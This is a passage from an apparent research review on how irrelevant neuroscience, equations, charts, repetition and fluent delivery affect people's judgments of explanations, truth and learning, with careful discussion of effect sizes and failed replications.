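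Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, combined 60 experiments from 28 publications on neuroscience in text or images, including experiments on mock jurors. Their preprint gives a total of 13,088 participants, while Väth and colleagues give 13,800 for the journal version. The average effect in the preprint was a Hedges' g of 0.25, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.31. Hedges' g is Cohen's d with a small correction for experiments with few participants.

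An effect of 0.25 standard deviations is small. If we picked one person who had read an explanation with neuroscience and one who had read it without, the first would give the higher rating about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if neuroscience made no difference. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.8, as in the 2015 experiments by Weisberg and colleagues, the effect would be about 0.45 points. In those experiments, good explanations were rated 0.71 points higher than bad ones.

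The confidence interval is for the average effect only. Bennett and McLaughlin also report a prediction interval of −0.22 to 0.72, which estimates where the true effect in a new experiment of this kind would fall. Neuroscience may therefore have a fairly large effect in some settings, while in others it may do nothing or make an explanation look worse. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, this interval implies that about one in seven is below zero.

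Real differences between experiments, rather than chance, account for an estimated 87.2 per cent of this variation between results (a statistic called I²). Speaking of a single effect with a single size is therefore misleading. *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy* (2023), the journal version, says that there is "more than one type of neuroscience explanations effect".

Bennett and McLaughlin also found evidence of publication bias, meaning that null results had stayed unpublished, so the average of 0.25 is probably too high. But publication bias is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Michael and colleagues published their five experiments on wording alongside ten on images that mostly found no effect, so they were willing to report null results.

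### Why some experiments find larger effects

Bennett and McLaughlin compared groups of experiments to see where the variation came from. Text had a larger average effect than brain images, consistent with the replications above. Effects were also larger in within-subjects than in between-subjects designs.

People who see explanations both with and without neuroscience may treat the mention of the brain as a difference in quality. Part of the difference in effect size between the designs may also be statistical. Some researchers calculate a within-subjects effect size by dividing the average change in rating by the standard deviation of those changes. This is often smaller than the standard deviation of the ratings, so the same gain in points produces a larger effect size.

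An effect does not require a direct comparison, though. The novices in 2008 could not compare directly, but neuroscience still raised their ratings of bad explanations. McCabe and Castel found their largest effect in their only between-subjects experiment.

Effects were also larger when people rated their satisfaction or understanding than when they judged how convincing something was or gave a verdict. This makes sense because satisfaction is a reaction to the explanation itself. A verdict also depends on the law, the other evidence and what the juror thinks of the defendant, so one piece of neuroscience has less influence on it. Jurors also usually have only a few verdicts to choose from, so a slight change of opinion may not change their choice.

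These may not be three separate findings. Several of the juror studies used brain images, so a weak effect on verdicts may partly be a weak effect of images. Bennett and McLaughlin had planned to compare text with images and the two kinds of design, but they found the difference between outcomes without having planned to look for it. Researchers who look at many unplanned comparisons will find some differences that later fail to replicate.

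If the difference is real, irrelevant neuroscience affects how people feel about an explanation more than what they decide. In a summary of their work, Bennett and McLaughlin say neuroscience can give laypeople a sense of understanding, but that these effects "don't lead to objective changes in understanding". A reader may therefore feel more confident without learning anything, as Rhodes and colleagues feared in their study of news articles.

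### A classroom experiment and an online study

Väth and colleagues began with student ratings that did not match the original findings. Every year from 2008, biology and biochemistry students at Göttingen rated one of the four explanations of the curse of knowledge in a lecture on good scientific practice. The table gives the average ratings of 887 students on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Explanation | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
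|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Circular | −0.04 | 0.07 |

Adding the sentence about frontal lobe circuitry lowered the students' rating of the good explanation by 0.55 points and raised their rating of the circular one by just 0.11. In 2008, only the experts had rated good explanations lower when they contained neuroscience.

Väth and colleagues did not fit a statistical model to these ratings, but a rough calculation can indicate which gaps might be due to chance. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had some 220 students. A gap of 0.55 between two such groups would seldom occur by chance, even if the ratings were as spread out as the scale allows, but a gap of 0.11 easily could.

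The setting may have contributed to the result. The students were training in a natural science and did the exercise during a session on clear and accessible communication, which may have made them less patient with an unnecessary technical sentence. The experiment also used only one item. Online ratings of that item by people with a similar level of education followed the same order, but this is weak confirmation because each version of an item received only 16 to 32 ratings in the whole online study.

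Results also differed from year to year, and the pattern became stable only after about 400 students had taken part. There were 62 students in 2014 and 48 in 2019, or about 12 to 16 per explanation, so a lecturer who ran the exercise only once could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

In the online study, Väth and colleagues used all 18 phenomena from 2008 and recruited people through social media, email and websites. They preregistered the study, recording their plan and predictions before collecting the data. Participants placed themselves at one of six levels of expertise, from no high school diploma to an academic post in neuroscience or a related field. The researchers planned for 1,000 participants but ran out of time after 584 had started the survey, and only 430 of these rated any explanations. Contrary to their plan, they included people who had not rated all four explanations, but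 excluding them made no noticeable difference.

Good explanations received an average rating of 0.89 on a scale from −3 to +3, and circular ones 0.20. Adding neuroscience raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise, as in the original study. According to the estimates, this benefit disappears somewhere between a degree in natural sciences and a doctorate in neuroscience, and above that point neuroscience lowers ratings. The exact point is uncertain because the estimates depend on the assumption that the effect changes by the same amount with each step up the six levels of expertise.

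Experts were not significantly better than other people at telling good explanations from circular ones, and some gave circular explanations two or three points out of three. Their expertise seems to have protected them more from irrelevant neuroscience than from bad explanations in general, possibly partly because specialist knowledge helps people see that a sentence about the frontal lobes explains nothing but isn't needed to spot a circular explanation in plain words.

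In the original 2008 wording experiment, adding neuroscience improved novices' ratings of bad explanations but not of good ones. This interaction now looks like the least secure of the experiment's findings. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues did not find it in four experiments, and Weisberg and colleagues did not find it in 2015 when they controlled for length. Väth and colleagues also found no significant sign of it, but their result is weak evidence by itself because they had less than half of their planned sample, and detecting an interaction usually takes far more participants than detecting a simple difference. The five replications by Michael and colleagues couldn't test for the interaction because they compared only bad explanations.

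The choice of phenomenon mattered about as much as the quality of the explanation. In the statistical model, good explanations scored about 0.7 log-odds units higher than circular ones. (These units do not correspond to points on the rating scale.) The 18 phenomena ranged from 0.91 units below the average to 0.84 above it, so the gap between the highest-rated and lowest-rated phenomena was more than twice the gap between good and circular explanations. Väth and colleagues recommend that researchers examine their materials more closely before using them.

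Because of this variation, a large number of participants can't make up for a small number of items. The 887 students in Göttingen provide a fairly precise estimate for one explanation of the curse of knowledge, but little evidence about the other 17 phenomena. An experiment with few items may find a large effect or none, depending on which items the researchers happened to choose.

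## Do equations and terms from other sciences have the same effect?

Irrelevant equations and references to other sciences can also raise ratings, but the evidence for this is far thinner than for neuroscience, and much of it comes from single experiments with few items. One well-publicised claim, that a simple chart makes a drug seem more effective, failed to replicate in all four attempts.

### A meaningless equation

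Kimmo Eriksson moved from pure mathematics into social science, where he suspected that people admired mathematics too much to question it. He tested this in *The nonsense math effect* (2012) with 200 American users of Mechanical Turk who reported having a postgraduate degree. Each person read the abstracts of two published papers, one about food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait and the other about how a criminal record affects the chances of getting a job, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

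Eriksson added a sentence to the end of one of the two abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence, which he had adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times, introduced a mathematical model (TPP = T0 − fT0df² − fTPdf) that "is developed to describe sequential effects". Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for.

Ratings averaged 4.7 points higher for the abstract with the equation than for the one without it. The table gives the results by field of degree. The intervals are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

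| Field of degree | People | Average gain from the equation | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

The gain differed between fields by more than chance would usually produce (p = .006). Eriksson had predicted that scientists would be less impressed than people in the humanities and social sciences. The gap between those two groups was 7.9 points, with an interval from about 1 to 14, so the experiment supports a difference between them but leaves its size uncertain.

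The other two groups are too small to support firm conclusions. Eriksson's abstract lists medicine among the fields without an effect, while Good Authority's *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2013) reported that medical graduates were impressed. The medical group had only 16 people, so the data are compatible with either claim. The "other" group, with only 31 people from a mixture of subjects, showed the largest gain, but its difference from the humanities group could easily be chance.

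In the whole sample, 100 people saw the equation in each abstract, so it doesn't matter if one abstract was better. In a group as small as the 16 medical graduates, the split may have been uneven. If most of them saw the equation in the abstract they would have preferred anyway, part of their apparent gain would come from the abstract itself.

The result for scientists doesn't show that mathematical training protects people from the effect. Eriksson did not test anyone's mathematical skill, and he notes that science graduates may differ from others in other ways. Experience of reading research did not seem to help, since people who had read more than 100 research reports showed at least as large an effect as those who had read between 10 and 100. But most participants were not academics (88 per cent had a master's degree as their highest qualification), so Good Authority called the experiment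 "at best a pilot study" for conclusions about academia.

It is also unclear how far the raters were mistaken. They judged the research from a short summary, and the extra sentence said that the researchers had developed a mathematical model. Someone who could not follow the equation might reasonably have assumed that the full paper explained it, and given credit for the additional work. In an explanation of the curse of knowledge, by contrast, the reader has the whole argument and can see that mentioning the brain adds nothing to it. Eriksson did not test an equally irrelevant sentence in plain words, so the gain may also have come partly from length or from the mention of a model.

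Nobody appears to have published a direct replication. The experiment used two abstracts and one equation, so repeating it exactly would show little about other equations. Researchers would also need to vary the mathematics and compare it with a verbal description of the same model.

### Charts and chemical formulas

Aner Tal and Brian Wansink, then at Cornell University's Food and Brand Lab, made a broader claim in *Blinded with science* (2014). They reported three experiments in which people read about a new drug. In the first two, some people also saw a bar chart that repeated two numbers from the text. In the third, some saw the drug's chemical formula.

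In the first experiment, 61 participants read that the drug reduced the share of people who caught a cold from 87 to 47 per cent. Of those who read only the text, 10 out of 31 said the drug did not really reduce illness, compared with 1 out of 29 of those who also saw the chart. In the second experiment, with 56 students, the chart again increased belief in the drug, especially among those who said they believed in science. In Cornell's press release on Newswise, *Blinded by non science*, Tal concluded that "anything that looks scientific can make information you read a lot more convincing".

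A chart can also persuade people for a good reason, by helping them understand the numbers. Tal and Wansink tried to rule this out by asking the students, about half an hour later, by what percentage the drug had reduced illness. Those who had seen the chart did not do significantly better. But Dragicevic and Jansen point out in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* that the question tested whether people remembered a number, which they could do without understanding it. The result was also too imprecise to rule out a benefit. The chart's effect could have been anywhere from lowering the share of correct answers by 17 percentage points to raising it by 30.

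Dragicevic and Jansen therefore repeated the two chart experiments with a better test of understanding. They asked participants to imagine 20 people who would all catch a cold without the drug, and to estimate how many would still catch one with it. If the drug reduces the share of people who catch a cold from 87 to 47 per cent, the answer is 20 × 47/87, or about 11. If it reduces the share from 83 to 63 per cent, as in the second experiment, the answer is about 15.

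Four replications included 623 people. The last column of the table shows the average error of people who saw the chart divided by that of people who did not, so a value below 1 means the chart helped.

| Replication | Participants | Effect of the chart on belief in the drug | Error with the chart relative to text alone (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | No sign of an increase | 0.65 (0.44 to 0.98) |
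| 2 | 164 | No sign of an increase | 0.91 (0.63 to 1.35) |
| 3 | 176 | No sign of an increase | 0.78 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| 4 | 160 | A decrease | 0.97 (0.69 to 1.42) |

In the first replication, 90 per cent of people who read the text alone believed that the drug reduced illness, compared with 87 per cent of those who also saw the chart. Dragicevic and Jansen combined the results of all four replications and concluded that the chart probably improved understanding slightly and very likely made people less convinced.

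Even the gain in understanding may come from the chart's numerals rather than its bars. The gain was clear only in the first replication, where the text spelled out its numbers as words and only the chart showed them as numerals. In the other three replications, the version without a chart repeated the two key numbers as numerals.

The replications differed from the original mainly in how people responded to the text alone. In Tal and Wansink's second experiment, people without a chart rated their belief in the drug at 4.7 out of 9. In the first replication, the equivalent group rated it at 6.5. A chart, like a brain image, may do less to persuade people who already believe the text. But that would not explain why the chart lowered belief in the fourth replication. Dragicevic and Jansen suggest that the label "Control" on one bar may have reminded people that the numbers came from a trial,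 and so made them more cautious.

Differences between the participants probably don't explain the failure to replicate. The fourth replication recruited Americans on Mechanical Turk, as Tal and Wansink had done in their first experiment, and most of them reported a strong belief in science. People with a stronger belief in science rated the drug higher, but equally so with and without the chart.

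FORRT's *Blinded with science*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the paper by Dragicevic and Jansen as a failed replication and records no others. But they tested only the charts. The formula experiment is closer to Eriksson's equation, and no independent team seems to have repeated it. According to FoodNavigator's *Blinded by science?* (2014), people who saw the formula (C21H29FO5) expected the drug to work for 5.9 hours, while people who read a description in words expected 3.8. Better understanding is a less plausible explanation for this result, because a layperson cannot work out from a formula how long a drug will last.

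### The status of the original paper

Wansink's misconduct is a further reason to want independent evidence for the formula result. In September 2018, a Cornell faculty committee found that he had committed academic misconduct, including "misreporting of research data" and "problematic statistical techniques" (The Cornell Daily Sun, *Cornell Prof Brian Wansink Resigns After Academic Misconduct Investigation*, 2018). That week the medical journal JAMA retracted six of his studies. According to KQED, he had not kept the original data, and Cornell could not vouch for the results.

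By then, journals had retracted 13 of his papers and corrected at least 15, according to FoodNavigator's *Cornell finds food researcher Brian Wansink guilty of academic misconduct* (2018). WRVO (2018) later reported that the findings Cornell released included data falsification. Wansink admitted statistical mistakes but told reporters he had never committed fraud or intentionally misreported data, according to the Associated Press (2018).

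These findings do not show that the chart and formula experiments were unsound. The journal had not retracted the paper by March 2018, according to Discover's *Three Years Later, Coauthor of “Blinded with Science” Paper Has Made Some Ironic Retractions* (2018). Tal told the magazine that he had designed, run and analysed the study himself, and that another researcher had reanalysed one of the datasets and reached the same results. A reanalysis can confirm the calculations, but testing whether the effect is real requires new participants, and four groups of them showed no sign of it for the charts.

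### Do people prefer explanations from a more basic science?

Neuroscience may appeal to people because it describes behaviour in terms of smaller parts. According to this reductive hypothesis, people prefer explanations that refer to a more basic science, even when the reference explains nothing. Scientists often do explain things this way. For example, chemists explain how molecules behave in terms of atoms. People may therefore have learned to expect a good explanation to refer to a more basic science, without checking whether the reference explains anything in the case at hand.

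Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, tested the hypothesis across six sciences. They arranged these in a hierarchy of social science, psychology, neuroscience, biology, chemistry and physics, with each science explained most directly by the next. They wrote good and bad explanations of 24 phenomena, four from each science, with and without irrelevant content from the next science in the hierarchy. For physics, which comes last, the added content referred to smaller particles or more fundamental forces.

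The 259 people in the final sample each rated 12 explanations from −3 to 3. The researchers assigned people at random to see added content in all of their explanations or in none. The versions of each explanation differed by no more than four words in length, and experts in each field confirmed that the added content explained nothing further.

Explanations with content from a more basic science were rated 1.26 on average, compared with 1.04 for those without it. This gain of 0.22 points is small (d of about 0.12) and less than a fifth of the difference between good and bad explanations. Weisberg and colleagues found a similar gain of 0.23 points in 2015 when they added neuroscience and controlled for length.

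| Phenomena from | Irrelevant content from | Effect on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Smaller particles or more basic forces | Higher, but only marginally significant |
| Chemistry | Physics | Higher, but only marginally significant |
| Biology | Chemistry | Higher, but only marginally significant |
| Neuroscience | Biology | Higher, but only marginally significant |
| Psychology | Neuroscience | 0.43 points higher |
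| Social science | Psychology | 0.23 points lower |

Psychology was the only science with a clearly significant gain on its own. For the four sciences with marginal results (p between .05 and .10), the overall average implies a typical gain of roughly a quarter of a point. These gains are not independent evidence of an effect, because the same people rated all six sciences. If those who saw the added content happened to be more generous raters, they would have rated every science higher. Their lower ratings in social science are some evidence against this.

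Among the Mechanical Turk workers, the added content raised ratings of bad explanations from 0.52 to 0.99, but ratings of good ones only from 1.71 to 1.80. Among the undergraduates, its effect did not differ between good and bad explanations. The workers' results match the pattern that Weisberg and colleagues found with neuroscience in 2008, which later researchers have mostly failed to find.

One of the biology items also shows how hard it is to write content that adds nothing. Male anole lizards bob their heads to attract females, but they also do it more when another male is nearby. The good explanation is that they are defending their territory and that bobbing is a sign of aggression. The bad one is only that they are seeking mates and that bobbing is common in the mating season. The researchers added a statement to both that aggressive behaviour is associated with testosterone and other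 hormones.

The added sentence about hormones contributes little to the good explanation, which already mentions aggression. But the bad explanation doesn't mention aggression, and there the added sentence hints at the right answer. A reader who preferred the version with hormones may have been responding to that hint. With only four items per science, one such item could account for a noticeable part of the gain in biology.

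### Is prestige a better explanation?

The more basic sciences also tend to be more prestigious, so the results could reflect respect for those sciences. Hopkins and colleagues asked people to rate the rigour, difficulty and prestige of each science. The combined ratings mostly followed the hierarchy, except that people rated neuroscience above biology, chemistry and physics.

This exception allows a rough test of whether people respond to a science's prestige or prefer more basic sciences. Biology is less admired than neuroscience but more basic, so adding it to a neuroscience explanation should have helped only if people prefer more basic sciences. Ratings rose slightly, which favours the reductive hypothesis, although the result was only marginally significant.

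The results for social science are a problem for both accounts. Psychology is more basic than social science and people rated it more highly, but adding it to social science explanations lowered their ratings. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that people dislike explanations in terms of persons, perhaps because they doubt that psychology is a proper science. That would explain why neuroscience raises the ratings of psychology explanations but psychology doesn't raise the ratings of social science explanations.

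In a 2018 study, Weisberg and colleagues found little sign of this dislike. They gave 82 people descriptions of phenomena from five sciences, without explanations, and asked which of six methods would help scientists investigate them. The methods ranged from "analyzing atomic structure" to "analyzing society-level statistics", with one for each science in the hierarchy. People chose the psychology method most often. For social science phenomena, they generally preferred methods from social science or psychology, so they don't seem to think psychology is irrelevant to social science.

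People in this study did not generally prefer more basic sciences either, and chose methods from them less often than chance would predict. When they had to pick the single best method, they picked one from the same science as the phenomenon 58 per cent of the time, one from a more basic science 39 per cent of the time and one from a higher level 3 per cent of the time. Random choice would have given about 17 per cent for the same science and about 50 per cent for a more basic one, because more of the available methods came from more basic sciences.

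When participants chose a method from a more basic science as the best, it was usually from the next level down. They chose a method from one level down on 31 per cent of trials, from two levels down on 6 per cent and from three levels down on 1 per cent. This may help explain why Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found that neuroscience improved explanations of behaviour more than genetics or physics did. Genetics and physics are more basic than neuroscience, but they are further from behaviour, and people may see them as irrelevant.

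People again treated neuroscience differently from the other sciences. For psychological phenomena, they were more likely than average to pick the next science down, neuroscience, as the best source of a method, although this appeared only after the researchers removed the neuroscience phenomena from the analysis. For neuroscience phenomena, people picked biology as the best source on just 1 per cent of trials, which fits poorly with the slight gain Hopkins and colleagues found from adding biology to neuroscience explanations.

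The two studies tested different things, so their results do not directly contradict each other. A person can know which methods are relevant to a problem and still be impressed by an irrelevant sentence in a finished explanation. Weisberg and colleagues give more weight to the ratings because people usually encounter finished explanations, and the researchers still believe that people generally prefer more basic sciences. But if people simply thought that lower levels explain more, they should have chosen methods from those levels more often. The 2018 results suggest a narrower preference for the level just below the phenomenon, especially when that level is the brain.

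### Comparing the evidence

The table compares neuroscience with the other kinds of technical content. The effects are not on a common scale, because the researchers asked people to judge different things.

| Technical content | Main result | Support from other experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience in words | An average gain of about 0.25 standard deviations, including experiments with images | Dozens of experiments by several teams, with widely varying results |
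| Jargon in circular explanations | 0.40 points more satisfying on a seven-point scale | Also found with invented terms |
| Content from the next more basic science | 0.22 points on a seven-point scale | Strongest for psychology, reversed for social science |
| A meaningless equation | 4.7 points out of 100 | No known replication |
| A chemical formula | About two hours longer expected effect | No known replication |
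| A simple chart | Greater belief in a drug | Four failed replications |

After neuroscience, jargon has the strongest evidence of an effect, and some evidence suggests it also affects what people believe about medicine. Dragicevic and Jansen cite an experiment by Haard, Slater and Long (2004) in which needless scientific jargon made messages promoting unproven treatments more persuasive.

The reported effects of equations and formulas are plausible but could easily turn out to be smaller or limited to certain materials. Pictures such as brain images and charts seemed to raise ratings in early experiments but not in larger ones, while added wording has usually continued to raise them. Equations and formulas are harder to classify because readers who cannot follow the symbols may treat them much like pictures.

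## Does easy reading make a claim or an explanation seem better?

Ease can make a claim seem truer or a lesson seem more instructive, but the size of the effect depends on the source of the ease. In most experiments, people judge a statement to be truer when it is repeated, while printing it in a more readable colour raises their judgment only slightly. Students rate a lecturer more highly after a polished lecture and often feel they have learned more, but their test scores usually don't improve. Replications did not support the well-known claim that a hard-to-read typeface makes people reason better.

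Adding a sentence about the brain changes the content of an explanation, even if the sentence is irrelevant. In many experiments on ease of reading or listening, researchers keep the wording the same and change only the print or the speaker's delivery, so better content cannot explain higher ratings.

### How ease becomes a judgement

The proposed mechanism begins with something that makes material quicker or easier to take in. Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, list strong contrast between print and background, readable handwriting and typefaces, clear sound and a familiar accent. Repetition and longer viewing times also help, according to *Processing Fluency as the Source of Experiences* (2002). The reader feels this ease but seldom knows what caused it, and may treat the feeling as information about whatever they are judging.

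The sentence "Osorno is in Chile" can be easy to read because it is printed in dark type or because the reader has heard the fact before. A reader who mistakes the first kind of ease for the second may conclude that the claim is familiar and therefore probably true. If asked how well they have learned the fact, the same reader may take the ease as a sign that they will remember it. When judging an explanation, they may take ease of reading as a sign that the steps fit together.

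If this account is right, people should stop relying on the feeling once they notice another source for it, such as unusually clear print. Different sources of ease should also have similar effects when people don't notice the sources. The experiments only partly support the second prediction.

Researchers often infer the feeling of ease from its supposed effects without measuring it. Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues, in *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students’ Perceptions of Instructors*, describe a 2012 study that was an exception. People learned foreign words from either pictures or English translations. They found the pictures easier to study and expected to remember the words paired with pictures better, but the pictures did not improve their memory.

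Other effects that seem to come from ease of reading may have a different cause. People expect to remember words in large print better than words in small print, and researchers have often cited this as an example of fluency. But according to Undorf (2017), Mueller and colleagues found in 2014 that the effect does not depend on how easily people take in the words. It may instead come from a belief that large print is more memorable.

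### Clear print and uninformative photographs

*Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) is the standard demonstration for judgments of truth. Reber and Schwarz showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements that a certain city was in a certain country, half of them about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which stood out against the white background, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read.

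Reber and Schwarz found that students judged clearly visible statements true more often than less visible ones, although a statement's colour was unrelated to its truth. They judged the less visible statements true about as often as they would have by guessing.

The effect was small, with a d of about 0.13. The gain from irrelevant neuroscience was similar in the first of the 2015 studies by Weisberg and colleagues, although the two experiments measured different things. Researchers comparing two separate groups would need about 930 people in each to detect a difference of this size four times out of five. Later experiments with colour contrast and typefaces have mostly found effects in the same direction, so the effect is probably real, but it is too weak to matter much in any single judgement.

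In 2012, Eryn Newman and colleagues tested whether photographs that provide no evidence for a claim could still make people more likely to judge it true. They showed people the names of celebrities, some with a photograph of the celebrity at work. One group judged the claim that each celebrity was alive, and another judged the claim that each was dead. When the names were unfamiliar, the photographs made people more likely to accept either claim.

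The photographs made people more likely to believe whichever claim they were judging. If the photographs had only made the celebrities seem alive, the second group would have become more sceptical. Short verbal descriptions had a similar effect, so the effect does not depend on pictures.

Ease is one possible reason, since a photograph helps people picture an unfamiliar person. But the photograph may also help them think of details that feel like evidence. In later experiments, Newman and colleagues found that photographs raised judged truth when people saw some claims with a photograph and others without, but not when each person saw only one kind of claim. This suggests that people respond to how easy a claim is compared with the ones around it. That may help explain why brain images had so little effect in the experiments by Michael and colleagues, in which each person read a single article.

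### Repeated statements

Repetition is the most thoroughly studied way of making a statement easier to read. In a typical experiment, people read a list of statements whose truth they are unlikely to know. Later they rate the truth of statements in a second list, which mixes some from the first list with new ones. They tend to rate the repeated statements as truer than the new ones, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

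*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 366 results from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. People judged statements as more true when they were repeated. The average effect was a Hedges' g of 0.37 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. The increase was similar for true and false statements, so repetition did not make people better at telling them apart.

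The exact figure is uncertain. Many of the original papers left out statistics needed for the calculation, so Ye and colleagues had to estimate them. The average ranged from 0.35 to 0.44, depending on the assumptions about the missing values. Few of the studies were preregistered, and only a handful of the articles came from outside Europe and North America. Ye and colleagues also cite a recent review in which 96 per cent of studies reported a significant effect. That is more than we would expect even for a real effect of this size, because many of the experiments were small.

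The results also vary widely. If the true effects are normally distributed, the variation Ye and colleagues report implies that about one in five is below zero. Some of these negative effects come from experiments in which researchers indicated during the first reading that certain statements were false. In such experiments, people on average judged the repeated statements slightly less true than new ones (g = −0.18).

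The effect of repetition also depends on what people do when they first read the statements. When they judged whether each statement was true, the average effect was only 0.10, with a confidence interval that included zero. When they did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting the statements were, it was 0.42. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, likewise found that repetition made advertising claims more believable except when people focused on accuracy. According to Ye and colleagues, the protection from focusing on accuracy seems to wear off after about two days.

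Repetition had a smaller effect on news headlines (0.17) than on the trivia and general knowledge statements that most researchers use (0.41). This may be partly because researchers choose trivia that people are unsure about, while many people can recognise an implausible headline. Repetition does not reliably help extremely implausible claims.

The illusory truth effect is nevertheless one of the more secure findings in this area. Many researchers have shared their raw data, so others can check the effect without relying on published averages. *An overview of TED*, a guide to one public database, lists 56 studies with 12,002 participants and 778,741 individual judgements.

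Earlier research also suggested that people find concretely worded statements truer than abstract ones, but the evidence for this is weaker. Henderson tried to replicate and extend the finding in two thesis experiments, and found no effect larger than the minimum size set in advance as worth caring about. Henderson then concentrated on repetition.

### Does repetition work through ease?

Repetition could make a statement seem truer without any feeling of ease. According to a rival account, the referential theory, reading a statement strengthens the links in memory between the things it mentions. When people read the statement again, it fits better with what they have in memory, and they judge its truth by that fit. The statement would also be easier to read, so both accounts predict most of the same results, and both could be right.

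Repeating a statement in different words helps test whether the effect depends on meaning, because having seen the original wording does little to make the new sentence easier to read. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between exact repetition and repetition of the meaning alone. The effect must therefore depend at least partly on meaning, which would fit either the referential theory or conceptual fluency (the ease of working out what something means).

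Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) also tested the accounts by teaching people to treat ease of reading as a sign that a statement was false. People learned this more readily when the ease came from colour contrast than from repetition. In a second experiment, people who had learned to distrust statements in clear print did not extend that distrust to repeated statements.

If clear print and repetition produced the same feeling, the lesson should have carried over. It didn't, which suggests either that people can tell the two kinds of ease apart or that repetition adds something else, such as a memory of having encountered the claim before. The second possibility would also help explain why repetition has a much larger average effect than colour contrast.

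*Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* (2026) tries to separate the stages of the judgement, using a model in which a person gathers evidence for "true" or "false" until there is enough to answer. People read repeated statements faster, as the ease account predicts. Repetition also gave them an initial lean towards answering "true". Whether it made them gather evidence faster depended on whether the analysis included reading time, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the statement itself and how much from a readiness to agree.

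### Polished and halting lectures

In 1973, researchers had an actor lecture to medical educators as "Dr. Myron L. Fox", an expert on the mathematics of human behaviour. According to Carpenter and colleagues, the lecture was deliberately empty, with unrelated jokes, vague references and contradictions, but he delivered it with authority and enthusiasm. More than 90 per cent of the audience found it interesting and well organised, and nobody reported suspecting a hoax. The researchers did not compare him with a dull speaker or test what anyone had learned, so the lecture is only an anecdote and does not measure the effect of delivery.

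Shana Carpenter and three colleagues ran a controlled version in 2013. They filmed one instructor delivering the same script twice. In the fluent video, she faced the camera and spoke confidently without notes. In the halting one, she hunched over a desk, read from notes, stumbled over words and paused awkwardly. Students gave her an overall rating of 4.2 out of 5 in the fluent video and 1.5 in the halting one.

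Students who watched the fluent video predicted they would recall about twice as much as they did, while those who watched the halting video made roughly accurate predictions. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they recalled.

Each video lasted only about a minute and contained ten simple ideas, so students had little time to lose interest. Carpenter and colleagues therefore followed up in 2016 with a 22-minute lecture on signal detection theory, prepared for a real class. Students heard the instructor over slides and animations but did not see her. She spoke either smoothly or with stumbles, pauses and frequent "ums". The table shows the students' average predicted and actual scores on a 20-question test.

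| Experiment | Students | Time before the test | Predicted score (fluent / halting) | Actual score (fluent / halting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | About a minute | 62% / 62% | 66% / 65% |
| 2 | 102 | 10 minutes | 44% / 48% | 56% / 62% |
| 3 | 91 | One day | 63% / 57% | 60% / 52% |

Students again gave the fluent instructor much better ratings, but delivery did not significantly change their predictions in any of the three experiments. On average, weighted by the number of students, the fluent lecture raised predictions by about half a percentage point and scores by less than one point.

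In the third experiment, students who heard the fluent lecture rated their own learning higher (3.32 out of 5, against 2.77) and also did better on the test, so their feeling of having learned more was correct on average. Because the other two experiments found no such advantage in test scores, the difference may have been due to chance, but a halting lecture could also be harder to remember after a day.

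Carpenter and colleagues think the longer lecture gave students other things to base their predictions on. In the third experiment, most students reported basing their prediction on the difficulty of the material and their own ability to learn. Among the 33 who reported relying on the instructor, those who had heard the fluent lecture overestimated their scores and the others did not. This is weak evidence, because only 12 of the 33 had heard the fluent lecture. Students also decided what to rely on after the lecture, so the two subgroups may have differed in other ways too.

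Other researchers have since found the original pattern with longer lectures. In *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning*, students watched a 31-minute lecture in which the instructor either moved about and spoke with expression or hunched over a podium and read in a monotone. Students who saw the livelier version believed they had learned more, but did no better on a test immediately afterwards or a day later. Witherby and Carpenter (2022) found the same for online lectures. Students could see the instructor in the 31-minute lecture but not in the 22-minute one, which may have made her delivery harder to ignore when they estimated their learning.

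The most consistent result is that delivery affects ratings of the instructor. In *Gender Bias Interacts With Instructor Disfluency to Negatively Affect Student Evaluations*, LaPaglia, Miller and Protexter (2022) varied both delivery and the speaker's gender in a short video, and found that the two combined to affect how students rated the speaker.

Delivery often, but not always, affects how much students feel they have learned. It is less certain that delivery has no effect on how much they actually learn. With 50 students in each group, an experiment would miss a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations about two times in three, so these studies could easily miss a modest benefit. They also tested people who had agreed to sit through a lecture for research, whereas students in a real course might stop attending if the lecturer were tedious.

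### Felt and tested learning in physics classes

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) describes a case where students felt they had learned less when they had learned more. The researchers randomly divided students in two introductory physics courses at Harvard into groups for two class meetings. One group had a lecture on static equilibrium and an active class on fluids, while the other had the reverse. 149 students took part.

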